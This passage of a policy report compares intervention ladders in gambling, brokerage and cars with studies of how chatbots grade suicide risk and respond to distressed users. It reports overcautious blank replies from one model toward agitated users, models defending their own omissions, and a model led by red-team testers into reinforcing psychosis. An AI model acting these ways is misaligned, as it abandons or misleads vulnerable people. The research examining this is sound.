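- how he gambles, for example whether he chases losses
- what he tells the company
- how he uses tools such as deposit limits
- account details such as failed deposits

The company must match its response to the "number and level" of these signs. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022, last updated in 2023) sorts responses into five levels.

| Strength | Examples |
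| --- | --- |
| Early | Pop-ups about gambling tools, information about spending, a temporary limit while the company makes checks |
| Medium | A phone call, details of where to get help, less direct marketing |
| Medium-strong | Making the customer set a spending limit, showing him fewer products |
| Strong | No marketing or new bonuses, a spending limit or a break that the company imposes |
| Very strong | Closing the account |

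The guidance sets out a real ladder, but it places marketing oddly high. A customer with nothing wrong loses little when the adverts stop, so a company should need very little evidence to stop them. Yet the guidance only limits direct marketing at the medium level and doesn't stop it completely until the strong level. The company loses more than the customer when marketing stops, which may be why this step comes so late.

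Under the rules, a gambling company must do more when its earlier steps have not worked, but it must go straight to a strong response where that is appropriate. If a customer talks about harming himself, for example, staff should follow a procedure that includes calling the emergency services where necessary. If he mentions a brain injury, or medication that makes people take more risks, the guidance lists closing his account as a possible response. A company can therefore close his account after one remark to customer service, before anyone knows whether the injury or medication affects his betting.

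Nobody has set how much evidence each level needs. The code requires quick, automatic action on "strong indicators of harm", but each company decides what counts as strong. Companies have a reason to require a lot of evidence before acting, because they earn money from people who gamble heavily. According to the Gambling Commission, many used to rely mainly on deposit or loss thresholds, and often set them far above what most people can spend on leisure.

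As a partial remedy, the Commission requires a minimum number of interventions. Each year, the share of customers a company contacts or otherwise acts on must at least match the rate of problem gambling among people who use its kind of product. This identifies companies that make little effort to find problem gamblers, but it doesn't test whether they find the right people. If the rate were 1 per cent, a company with 100,000 customers could meet the minimum by sending pop-ups to 1,000 people who don't have a gambling problem.

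Customers can contest automatic decisions that affect them. Under the code, staff must also review how the automatic process worked in each customer's case. The guidance is less strict. The company must tell customers about the decision and their right to object, but a person has to review it properly only if they do object. That works for customers who are well and annoyed enough to object, but those who are ashamed of their losses may never do so, even if the company chose the wrong response for them.

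### When spending triggers a check

The amount a customer deposits is a poor guide to whether he can afford it. A surgeon may be able to afford a £1,000 loss that would ruin a cleaner. The Commission has therefore introduced one financial check and is preparing another. A customer's spending triggers both.

The check already in force searches public records for bankruptcy, formal arrangements with creditors and court judgments over unpaid debts. Gambling companies had to run it when a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) reached £500 in 30 days. The Gambling Commission scheduled the threshold to fall to £150 on 28 February 2025.

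Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, report on the check at the £500 threshold, using data from companies that serve about 90 per cent of British online gamblers. In the first three months, companies checked an average of 7 per cent of active accounts, and 78 per cent of checks came back within ten minutes. Most companies found the results useful, and a few reported complaints from customers. These figures show that the check is quick and practical, but not whether it reduced anyone's losses.

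Webster and Sutcliffe also found that some companies reacted too strongly. A court judgment can concern a large debt or a disputed bill, but some companies responded to one automatically, causing customers unnecessary trouble. The Commission reminded companies that they need not stop an account over a single judgment and suggested a deposit limit instead, which could be temporary while staff looked into the debt.

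The other check, the financial risk assessment, uses private credit records. Rhodes (2026) says in *Financial risk assessments update* that a company will receive an overall rating and be told whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt repayment plan. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce the assessments in stages, starting with the largest companies. Its *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) gives the net deposits above which a company must run one.

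| Stage | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The first stage has no start date yet. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in November that the Commission would confirm the timetable at the end of the year.

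Rhodes gives a good reason for making the check depend on spending. Credit records are sensitive, so a company should see them only when a lot of money is involved. This resembles Pugh's view that higher stakes call for a more thorough investigation of capacity. Once spending is high enough to justify a check, the company should base its response on what the check finds.

The Gambling Commission also treats spending as weak evidence of trouble. High spenders are two to five times as likely as other people to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. But if 2 per cent of the population had defaulted, at least 90 per cent of high spenders would not have. A company that limited everyone above the threshold would therefore mostly limit people who can pay their debts.

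A pilot found that 97 per cent of customers above the thresholds could be assessed without sending in documents. The Gambling Commission said that the pilot was not a live test and affected no consumers, so it could not show whether the assessments protect anyone. The law firm Harris Hagan reported that, in the pilot, a green rating meant different things at different credit agencies, and companies were unsure which responses would be proportionate. The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, says inconsistent results will lead companies to ask for documents after all, according to the Racing Post's *Controversial affordability checks on punters given green light by Gambling Commission*. Rhodes replies that where agencies differ, they are most likely to underestimate a customer's difficulties or to be updating their records at different speeds.

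At first, the Commission won't punish a company for failing to act on an assessment. Companies will have to collect the evidence before anyone has decided how they should use it.

### Do messages and limits work?

The lower steps of the gambling ladder depend on customers changing their own behaviour. To support personal messages, the Gambling Commission cites work by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths, who in 2015 compared two kinds of pop-up on an online slot machine, using samples of 800,000 playing sessions for each. Few players stopped after either message. The share was 0.67 per cent after a plain message about how long they had been playing, and about double that, 1.39 per cent, when the message also compared them with other players and encouraged them to reflect.

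Voluntary limits have done no better. In 2019 Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues published a randomised trial with more than 4,000 online slot players in Finland. Prompting players to set a deposit limit made no measurable difference to how much they lost. Players could choose a limit of any size, so a limit that the company imposes might do more. Both results fit the modest effects of nudges in general, and suggest that a company with strong evidence of harm shouldn't spend weeks on pop-ups.

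### Brokers and temporary holds

American stockbrokers often face a different danger, that someone else is trying to take the client's money. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates US brokerage firms. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of the Proposed Rule Change* (2017) allowed FINRA to give these firms two tools.

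Rule 4512 requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a "trusted contact" from each individual client. The firm can call this person if it suspects exploitation or is worried about the client's health, but the contact has no power over the account. Clients can decline to name anyone. Those who do name someone choose who may hear about their affairs, normally long before any trouble.

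FINRA Rule 2165 lets a firm delay a payment if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a "specified adult". The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) extended this to securities trades, such as a sale of shares. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, a specified adult is anyone aged 65 or older, or any younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to be impaired. A firm can therefore delay a 66-year-old woman's payment without evidence that she is impaired, as long as it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting her. The rule sets no minimum sum, and it permits a hold but doesn't require one.

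The grounds a firm must have for continuing the hold change over time. JD Supra's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2165* explains how the current limit of 55 business days is made up, and FINRA (2026) has proposed adding 90 more.

| Business days | What the firm needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 15 | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the client |
| 16 to 25 | An internal review that supports this belief |
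| 26 to 55 | A report to a state regulator, state agency or court |
| 56 to 145 (proposed) | Authorities that need more time, in three steps of 30 days |

The firm must start an internal review as soon as it places the hold. Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* adds that the firm's written procedures must give the job title of everyone who may authorise a hold. The firm has two business days to notify the client and his trusted contact, but it can leave out anyone it suspects of exploiting him. The client can then explain himself to the firm, and a state regulator or a court can end the hold early.

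A review that FINRA launched in 2019 found its measures for older investors helpful and effective, and recommended longer holds. But such a general finding doesn't establish how often holds stopped fraud and how often they delayed sound decisions. Critics worry mainly about delay. In March 2026, the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. The proposed maximum hold is 145 business days, or almost seven months.

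If the man with the mission is 40 and keeps his savings with an American broker, the firm can use Rule 2165 only when he is impaired and somebody is taking advantage of that. The rule doesn't apply if he is manic and gives his savings away on his own initiative, because nobody is exploiting him. It also doesn't apply if a swindler deceives him while he is thinking clearly, because he is neither old nor impaired.

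FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 would close one of these gaps by letting a firm delay a payment or trade for up to 10 business days, whatever the client's age, if the firm reasonably believes there is fraud. The broker would no longer have to decide whether the man is ill, which is the judgement she is least qualified to make. FINRA filed this proposal and the longer holds on 13 August 2026, and both need SEC approval to take effect.

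### Cars that warn and cars that stop

A car has only seconds to respond, because at 100 km/h it covers almost 100 metres in 3.5 seconds. Under the European Union's General Safety Regulation, all new cars have needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The drowsiness system has to react when a driver reaches about level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where staying awake takes some effort. The distraction system has to react when the driver has looked away from the road for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or faster, or for more than 6 seconds at lower speeds.

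Both rules require only a warning. A driver who is wide awake can ignore it, and the regulation forbids the system from passing its data to anyone else. A false alarm irritates the driver only for a moment, so the car can act on weak evidence, although drivers will learn to ignore a system that is often wrong.

Some cars go further and stop themselves. If the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist sounds a warning, then jolts the brakes, and finally stops the car with its hazard lights flashing. United Nations rules for cars that steer themselves in their lane set out a similar sequence. The car signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

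In 2021 the US Congress ordered a rule to prevent drunk driving. It would require new cars to detect an impaired driver without any action by the driver, and then to prevent or limit driving. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to cut off its funding in January 2026, by 268 votes to 164.

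The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has not proposed a rule or set a date for one. Its 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, says that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Cameras can watch a driver's eyes and face, but most of these systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. In 2024, NHTSA also listed telling different kinds of impairment apart as an unsolved problem. The distinction matters because a tired driver may need only a rest, while a drunk one shouldn't drive at all.

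Errors are the main obstacle. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA says that even a system that detected drunk drivers with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, counting both the sober drivers it stopped and the drunk ones it missed. The total could be higher, since one mistake in every thousand trips would come to 227 million. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to that accuracy.

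Figures in the same report allow a rough estimate of how this would affect drivers. It cites 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, and 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver was over the limit, which is about one death for every 10,000 drunk trips. A system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones. Nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober, and it would stop about 18,000 sober trips for each life saved. Many people would accept that if the harm were a ten-minute delay. At 99 per cent accuracy, the system would stop about 180,000 sober trips for each life saved, including some by people driving to hospital.

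The response also depends on when the car detects impairment. NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car from moving would probably work, but that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences, so it is also studying a warning light for drunk drivers. Breath-test locks, which already prevent drunk driving among people convicted of it, avoid much of the difficulty because the authorities have strong evidence about each driver before a lock is fitted, and the test measures alcohol directly.

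### Stronger evidence or higher stakes?

The gambling code ties stronger responses to more and clearer signs of harm, but those signs include the money and time a customer spends. If a man doubles his deposits, he has more to lose and looks more like a problem gambler, but the company can't tell from the increase alone whether it is evidence about his state of mind. The financial checks help by adding evidence from outside his betting, but they detect debt rather than impairment, so a man in a manic state with a perfect credit record will pass both.

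The brokers' rule separates evidence from stakes more clearly. The amount of money doesn't matter, and the first extension depends on a review that could prove the firm wrong. Later extensions depend less on evidence, because reporting a case to a state agency isn't further evidence of exploitation, and the agency may need another 30 days only because it is busy. Each extra month does more harm to a client who isn't impaired, so continuing the hold should require stronger evidence. FINRA could require the authorities to say at each extension what they have found.

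Cars that stop themselves come closest to matching each step to the evidence of impairment, even though the steps are timed. Almost any conscious driver will respond to a loud alarm and a jolt of the brakes, so one who doesn't is much more likely to be asleep or ill than he seemed ten seconds earlier. Like the chatbot's question about where the savings are going, the warning gives a person who is well an easy way to show it.

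Silence is much weaker evidence in gambling, because people ignore emails from bookmakers for all sorts of reasons and many never see them. When a company can't reach a customer it is worried about, the guidance says it may be appropriate to suspend or restrict his account until it can. Suspension may make sense as a way to get his attention, provided that one phone call is enough to restore the account, but the company shouldn't record his silence as a further sign of harm.

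## How well can language models grade risk and match their response to it?

A chatbot usually has only what the user types to go on, whereas a car can measure how long a driver has looked away from the road and a bookmaker can add up a customer's deposits. To use an intervention ladder, the chatbot has to notice that something may be wrong, grade how serious it is, and choose a response to match. It can do one of these well and another badly. For example, it can notice signs of danger but fail to distinguish a minor problem from an emergency, or it can recognize an emergency and still respond too weakly.

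Most of the research is about suicide, where psychiatrists already have severity scales to check a model against. In 2025 Ryan McBain of RAND led a comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), the researchers put 30 invented questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, to each chatbot 100 times. The chatbots generally did well at the two extremes, answering the safest questions and avoiding a direct answer to the most dangerous. Their answers to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent, as Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports. Those models are now out of date, and single questions don't show how a chatbot would respond over a whole conversation. But later studies also found problems at intermediate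 levels of risk, where a ladder is most useful.

Newer tests measure three abilities separately. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the type of crisis, grade the severity of suicidal risk on a five-level scale, and move from ordinary support to urgent help when they should. None of the 12 models tested did well in every area of the benchmark.

### Grading severity

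In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) report the most detailed test of risk grading. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist, assigned each post to one of four levels, which he adapted from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. Each level calls for a different response.

| Level | What the post shows | Response | Posts |
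| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign that the writer is at risk, such as worry about a friend | Make sure help is available | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Talk directly, make a safety plan, arrange follow-up | 54 |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts, with signs such as preparation or urgency | Prompt assessment, less access to means, perhaps more intensive care | 123 |
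| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | Emergency care | 212 |

The top level is a little too broad for this purpose because it groups people who describe a past suicide attempt with people who are about to make one, although only the second group may need an ambulance.

The researchers compared language models with OpenAI's moderation interface, a service that developers use to screen text for harmful content. It gives each post scores for self-harm, and the researchers chose cut-offs to turn those scores into the four levels. The language models received a prompt by Kim that defined each level and explained the distinctions a clinician would draw, such as between wishing to be dead and planning to die. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, performed best among the language models.

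| Measure | Moderation interface | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts at exactly the right level | 49% | 59% |
| Posts within one level | 86% | 89% |
| Average F1 across the four levels | 0.395 | 0.562 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.604 | 0.696 |
| F1 for separating the top two levels from the bottom two | 0.860 | 0.836 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the posts at a level and is usually right when it assigns a post to that level. Random guessing would average about 0.24 across the four levels. Weighted kappa measures agreement with Kim, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

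The interface was about as good as the language model at separating severe posts from less severe ones, but much worse at rating how severe they were. It tended to overestimate severity, putting 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the top level. A company that relied on it would treat those 21 people as emergencies, when they needed somebody to talk to them and arrange follow-up.

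Even the score of 0.860 is not far above the 0.79 that a rule calling every post severe would get, because 335 of the 516 posts belong to the top two levels. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 0.72 with Kim's prompt, which is worse than that rule.

The gap between the interface and the language models was wider on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, many of which did not mention suicide. Weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90 for the language models and about 0.40 for the interface. The interface's F1 for separating severe statements from the rest fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, which Krishnan and colleagues attribute to it over-escalating lower-risk statements. The interface must also have missed some severe statements, because calling all 405 sentences severe would score 0.5.

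It is uncertain how much the clinical prompt contributed to the language models' results. Kim devised the levels, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt, so a model that follows his prompt is more likely to match his labels. He wrote the prompt before he labelled anything, and two other psychiatrists never differed from him by more than one level on a sample of 20 posts, but he alone labelled the other 496. The researchers also set the interface's cut-offs by hand, and better ones might have raised its score. They did not test the language models with a prompt that only named the scale. The study is good evidence that a moderation score is a poor substitute for a grade of severity, but it is weaker evidence about the reasons.

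Every method did worst on Ideation, where the highest F1 was 0.324. There is no sharp line between a wish not to exist and ordinary misery, and a single post may not contain enough to tell them apart. These errors matter for an intervention ladder because a question or an offer of support is likely to be the right response to people at this level, and misgrading them leads to a response that is too strong or too weak.

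Neither a more powerful model nor more reasoning reliably improved the results. Claude Fable 5, a larger and much more expensive model, averaged 0.520 across the four levels. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 reason before answering, its average on the Reddit posts fell to 0.435, but its accuracy on the short statements rose from 72 to 77 per cent. Long, rambling posts may give a model more chances to depart from the scale as it reasons. A company would have to test its system on its own conversations, which don't closely resemble either set.

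Telling another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose the higher level when in doubt slightly improved its average F1, from 0.508 to 0.526. But nearly two thirds of the Reddit posts were at the top two levels. Very few ordinary chatbot users are in danger, so the same instruction would mostly produce false alarms among them.

### Why a flag isn't enough

Krishnan and colleagues argue that the question should be what response a person's situation calls for, rather than the yes-or-no question of whether he is at risk. Clinicians already focus on the response, because nearly everyone who writes in a crisis forum is at some risk. A clinician who does too little may miss the short period in which help could save him, but too strong a response may put him through a psychiatric evaluation he did not need or take away a place where he felt safe to talk, and he may not ask for help again. Too many false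 alarms also make staff worse at spotting the real ones.

This is a strong argument for grading risk among people already known to be in distress. A general chatbot must first find those people among hundreds of millions of users who want things like recipes or help with spreadsheets. As Krishnan and colleagues say, the Reddit posts can't show how well a system does that, because they all came from a crisis forum. A company still needs something like a flag to decide which conversations to grade.

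A severity grade measures how bad things would be if the words were sincere and about the writer, not how likely that is. If a novelist pastes in a chapter in which a character says goodbye to his family, the text may have every feature of the top level while the novelist is in no danger. A company needs both severity and probability to apply the formula for action thresholds, and it would be confusing the two if it treated "Attempt" as if it meant "almost certainly in danger".

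### From recognition to response

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users in distress. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 kinds of distress. For each conversation, a clinician also finalised a list of criteria for a good reply, usually about ten, and gave each a weight. For example, a reply might need to recognise that the user is describing a suicide attempt, or name a particular crisis service. Three language models then judged whether the replies of 25 models met each of the 6,901 criteria.

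The best model met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria, and the median model 71.4 per cent. Most models were very good at avoiding harm. The median model met 98 per cent of the criteria against moralising and about 95 per cent of those against harmful suggestions. It met 82.5 per cent of the criteria for recognising distress, 70 per cent for directing the user to help, and only 46 per cent for calming the situation with practical steps.

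In 35.3 per cent of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its final reply still missed at least one action that the clinician had specified under resources. This figure ranged from 15.9 to 69.6 per cent across models.

The 35.3 per cent figure mostly reflects incomplete or overly general advice rather than a failure to offer any route to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind it and found that 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help, although in some the route had disappeared by the final reply. In 8 per cent, no route was adequate to the risk the user had expressed, and 5.5 per cent offered no route at all. Multiplying that last figure by 35.3 per cent implies that, of every 100 conversations in which the model recognised the crisis, about 2 offered no route to human help, which is still a lot of people for a popular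 product.

Some of the missing actions reflect a difference of standards. The researchers showed 22 models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. The models could usually pick the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but they usually picked their own when asked only which was better to send. Such cases accounted for 85 per cent of the weight the models had lost. Where the failed criterion was about resources, 39 per cent of the models' explanations defended the omission. Leaving resources out may sometimes be right, since a list of phone numbers can interrupt a conversation that is calming somebody down. Rein and colleagues accept that their experiment can't settle this. A company therefore has to decide what a fitting response is before it can train a model to give one.

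Scores also barely changed with the user's stage, from thinking about self-harm to acting on it. Rein and colleagues are disappointed that models did not do better as the danger grew. But the clinicians wrote different criteria for each conversation, so similar scores mean that the models met about the same share of what each situation required. The models may still have replied differently to users at different stages.

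Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5 per cent of all attempts, apparently because of a content filter. This rate is an upper limit, because one blank tended to cause another later in the same conversation. Even so, the response was clearly disproportionate. Blanks were most common where a user was becoming agitated, at 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 per cent in the psychosis category and under 1 per cent where a user was planning suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have missed this problem.

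A chatbot can also withdraw gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past stay in a psychiatric hospital. As the conversations went on, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. But because risk factors accumulated with every message, we can't tell whether the model was reacting to the danger or to the length of the conversation.

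### How far to trust the scores

DistressBench has limits as a guide for designing a ladder. The conversations are simulations in English, and the criteria assume American crisis services. Longer replies score higher, presumably because they are more likely to mention what the clinicians wanted. The top-ranked model's median reply was 747 words, which a frightened person may not read. The median across all the models was 320 words, and a correction for length moved the top-ranked model to seventh place.

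The clinicians agreed fairly well on most of the criteria, but less well on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, where they gave the same verdict about 75 per cent of the time. The instructions had not said whether a reply must name the distress or could show understanding without naming it. When three clinicians rated how safe each reply was as the conversation went along, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa of about 0.03), and Rein and colleagues withdrew that part of the study. The clinicians also did not agree on which replies they would be willing to send. A high score therefore means that a reply contains what one clinician asked for, but it is weak evidence that other clinicians would think the reply good as a whole.

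Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found better agreement on whole conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work at Spring Health, a mental-health company, and were checking its automated test, VERA-MH. Language models played ten invented users with different levels of suicidal risk in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, including whether the chatbot had detected the risk, checked it, and guided the user to human care. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

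This is encouraging, because a company can't pay three clinicians to read every test conversation. But when two clinicians disagreed, most often one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other rated it as potentially very harmful. The four language models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges also missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings that a majority of clinicians had put in the most harmful category. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reported an earlier study in which models rated replies as more appropriate than experts did, so companies have some reason to suspect that automated judges are too lenient. The main judge in the VERA-MH study, however, was too lenient about as often as it was too strict.

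The clinicians found the simulated users' problems mostly realistic but their way of talking only somewhat realistic. The users were supposed to vary in how openly they disclosed their thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5 per cent of the time. People who only hint at their thoughts are the hardest to help, so a test needs simulated users that reliably hint when they are meant to.

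The chatbots' most common serious fault was failing to check clearly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The main judge gave the worst rating for this reason in half of the 90 conversations. A chatbot that moves from sympathy to a helpline number without asking has not found out whether the user needs the number.

These tests are much better at catching a response that is too weak than one that is too strong. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that wrongly flags danger is rated "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". DistressBench gives a reply credit for each criterion it meets and penalizes an unnecessary alarm only if the clinician wrote a criterion against it. This scoring is defensible when the alarm only gives the user a phone number, but it would be a bad guide to whether a chatbot should call someone's sister. A company that trained its model on such scores alone could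 end up with one that overreacts.

### What OpenAI's figures count

The base rates used to test the invented detector came from estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. Based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that 1.2 million people a week (0.15 per cent) showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 (0.07 per cent) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that 0.15 per cent showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that OpenAI called the figures rough and said the categories overlap.

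The figures are based on what appeared in conversations. Nobody interviewed these users, so some of the 560,000 may have been well, and manic users whose conversations showed no signs of mania would be missed. The figures also depend on how accurate OpenAI's detection was, and OpenAI warned that events this rare are hard to measure. If its system wrongly flagged one well user in a thousand, the false alarms would outnumber the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

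The estimates are also weekly, so if different people are in crisis each week, many more will be affected over a year. They don't show whether ChatGPT made anybody worse or whether people in distress were more likely to turn to it.

For a ladder that deals with impairment in general, the biggest omission from the estimates is other causes of poor judgement, such as drunkenness, exhaustion, early dementia and shock after a bereavement. Together these are probably far more common than psychosis, so the 0.07 per cent should not be taken as the share of users whose decisions need checking.

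OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave the desired response in 92 per cent of conversations with signs of problems such as psychosis or mania, up from 27 per cent before the update, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. That would be a large improvement, but OpenAI defined the desired response and tested its own product.

### Agreement is not prediction

A model that agreed perfectly with a psychiatrist about a post would match only what he could infer from the post. Kim judged the posts without interviewing the writers, seeing their medical histories or knowing what happened to them afterwards. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide for the non-profit Partnership on AI, point out that the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts, which most AI systems can't access. They also quote Robert Litman, who helped found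 the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

Researchers can check risk ratings against outcomes when they have the records. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals in the Boston area. The researchers compared clinicians' risk ratings with emergency visits for suicide attempts over the following 90 and 180 days, and tested whether computer models could improve the predictions. The benchmarks for chatbots have no comparable outcome data because the users in them are either invented or anonymous.

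The evidence needed to justify a response depends on its rung on the ladder. Someone who writes that he can't go on deserves a kind reply and an offer of help, whether or not he would ever have harmed himself. The chatbot needs to understand his message, and agreement with clinicians is a reasonable test of that. But the main reason to alert a relative or the police is to prevent harm that would otherwise happen. A company that wants to justify such steps needs evidence that they do prevent it, such as a trial that compares outcomes for users who get different responses.

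The tests are also a poor measure of step-down. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation. In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so a helpful reply can't calm the user down, and nearly all the longer conversations have only three user messages. A model could do well on this test and still treat a person as an emergency an hour after the danger had passed.

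### Mania, delusion and unusual lives

There is the least research on cases like that of the man with the mission. None of the 23 kinds of distress in DistressBench is mania, though 36 of the conversations involve psychosis and 21 involve impulsive behaviour. The six types of crisis in TRUSTMH-BENCH include violent thoughts and risky behaviour but neither mania nor psychosis. We can't infer from results about suicide how well a model can judge whether somebody is able to weigh up a bank transfer.

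Rein and colleagues had testers try to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, into bad behaviour over about 40 exchanges. In 10 of the 20 transcripts, the testers recorded that the model had reinforced psychosis. Because they were trying to make it fail, the result doesn't show how often ordinary long conversations go wrong. It does suggest that a model which behaves well at the start of a conversation may go along with a delusion later, when it should be growing more careful.

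The opposite mistake, treating an unusual person as ill, gets less attention. Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief a delusion if other members of the person's culture share it, so "God has told me to go" does not show by itself that a man is ill. A teenager who writes "I'm dead" may mean that a video was funny. Disorganised speech can be a sign of psychosis, but a model trained mostly on standard English may mistake an unfamiliar dialect, or the English of a tired person writing in a third language, for confusion.

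Existing fairness tests don't establish how often this happens. DistressBench found almost no difference in scores between conversations with adults and with under-18s, but age is the only user characteristic it compares. Xiong and colleagues compare the support that models give to people of different race, gender, age, religion and income. They first remove any wording that might hint at the speaker's background, so that only the stated identity varies. This is a sensible way to detect prejudice against that identity, but it also removes dialect. They score replies for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness, which would not reveal whether the model had judged the user to be ill.

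A better test would use pairs of people who say similar things, such as a missionary and a man in a manic episode. A clinician would first interview each person to establish their condition. The test would then measure how often a model grades the well person as impaired, and whether one question is enough to correct the mistake. Until somebody runs such a test, a company has good reason to respond with a question when a model flags possible mania or delusion, but very little reason to go further without other evidence.

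## What do chatbot companies do when a user seems to be in danger?

OpenAI has built something like an intervention ladder for ChatGPT, though it added the steps one at a time and doesn't present them that way. On the lower steps, the chatbot acts alone by responding sympathetically, suggesting a break, giving a helpline number or refusing a request. On the higher steps, people at OpenAI read the conversation and may alert a parent, a friend or the police. The lower steps apply to many kinds of distress, but OpenAI has announced the higher ones only for suicide, self-harm and violence. The man who wants to move his savings has mentioned none of these, so he would probably get nothing stronger than a careful reply and a suggestion to rest, however ill he seemed.

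### ChatGPT's ladder

The table arranges the steps roughly from least to most intrusive, using OpenAI's descriptions from August 2025 to October 2026.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | What others learn | Can it be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supportive reply | Signs of distress | ChatGPT | Nothing | The user can ignore it |
| Suggested break | A very long session | ChatGPT | Nothing | The user can ignore it |
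| Helpline number | Suicidal intent | ChatGPT | Nothing, unless the user calls | The user can ignore it |
| Refusal | A request for instructions for self-harm or violence | ChatGPT and automatic filters | Nothing | The user can explain or ask for something else |
| Ended chat, then a paused account | Fixation on violence, then several ended chats | Software ends the chat, OpenAI may pause the account | Nothing so far | The pause is temporary |
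| Alert to parents | Acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | Reviewers, after an automatic flag | That something may be wrong, without the conversation | No |
| Trusted Contact notice | A serious concern about suicide | Reviewers, after an automatic flag | That suicide came up, without the conversation | No |
| Account ban | A serious breach of the rules, such as planning violence | Reviewers, after an automatic flag | Usually nothing, but parents of a linked teenager get an alert | The user can appeal |
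| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Reviewers, with experts for hard cases | The user's account | No |

Supportive replies matter most for people like the man with the mission. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive day and night. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and that its curious questions might encourage the belief. It planned an update that would make ChatGPT explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest before he does anything else. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because a user who is joking loses only a few seconds. But OpenAI named no further step for a user who replies that he feels great and is about to drive.

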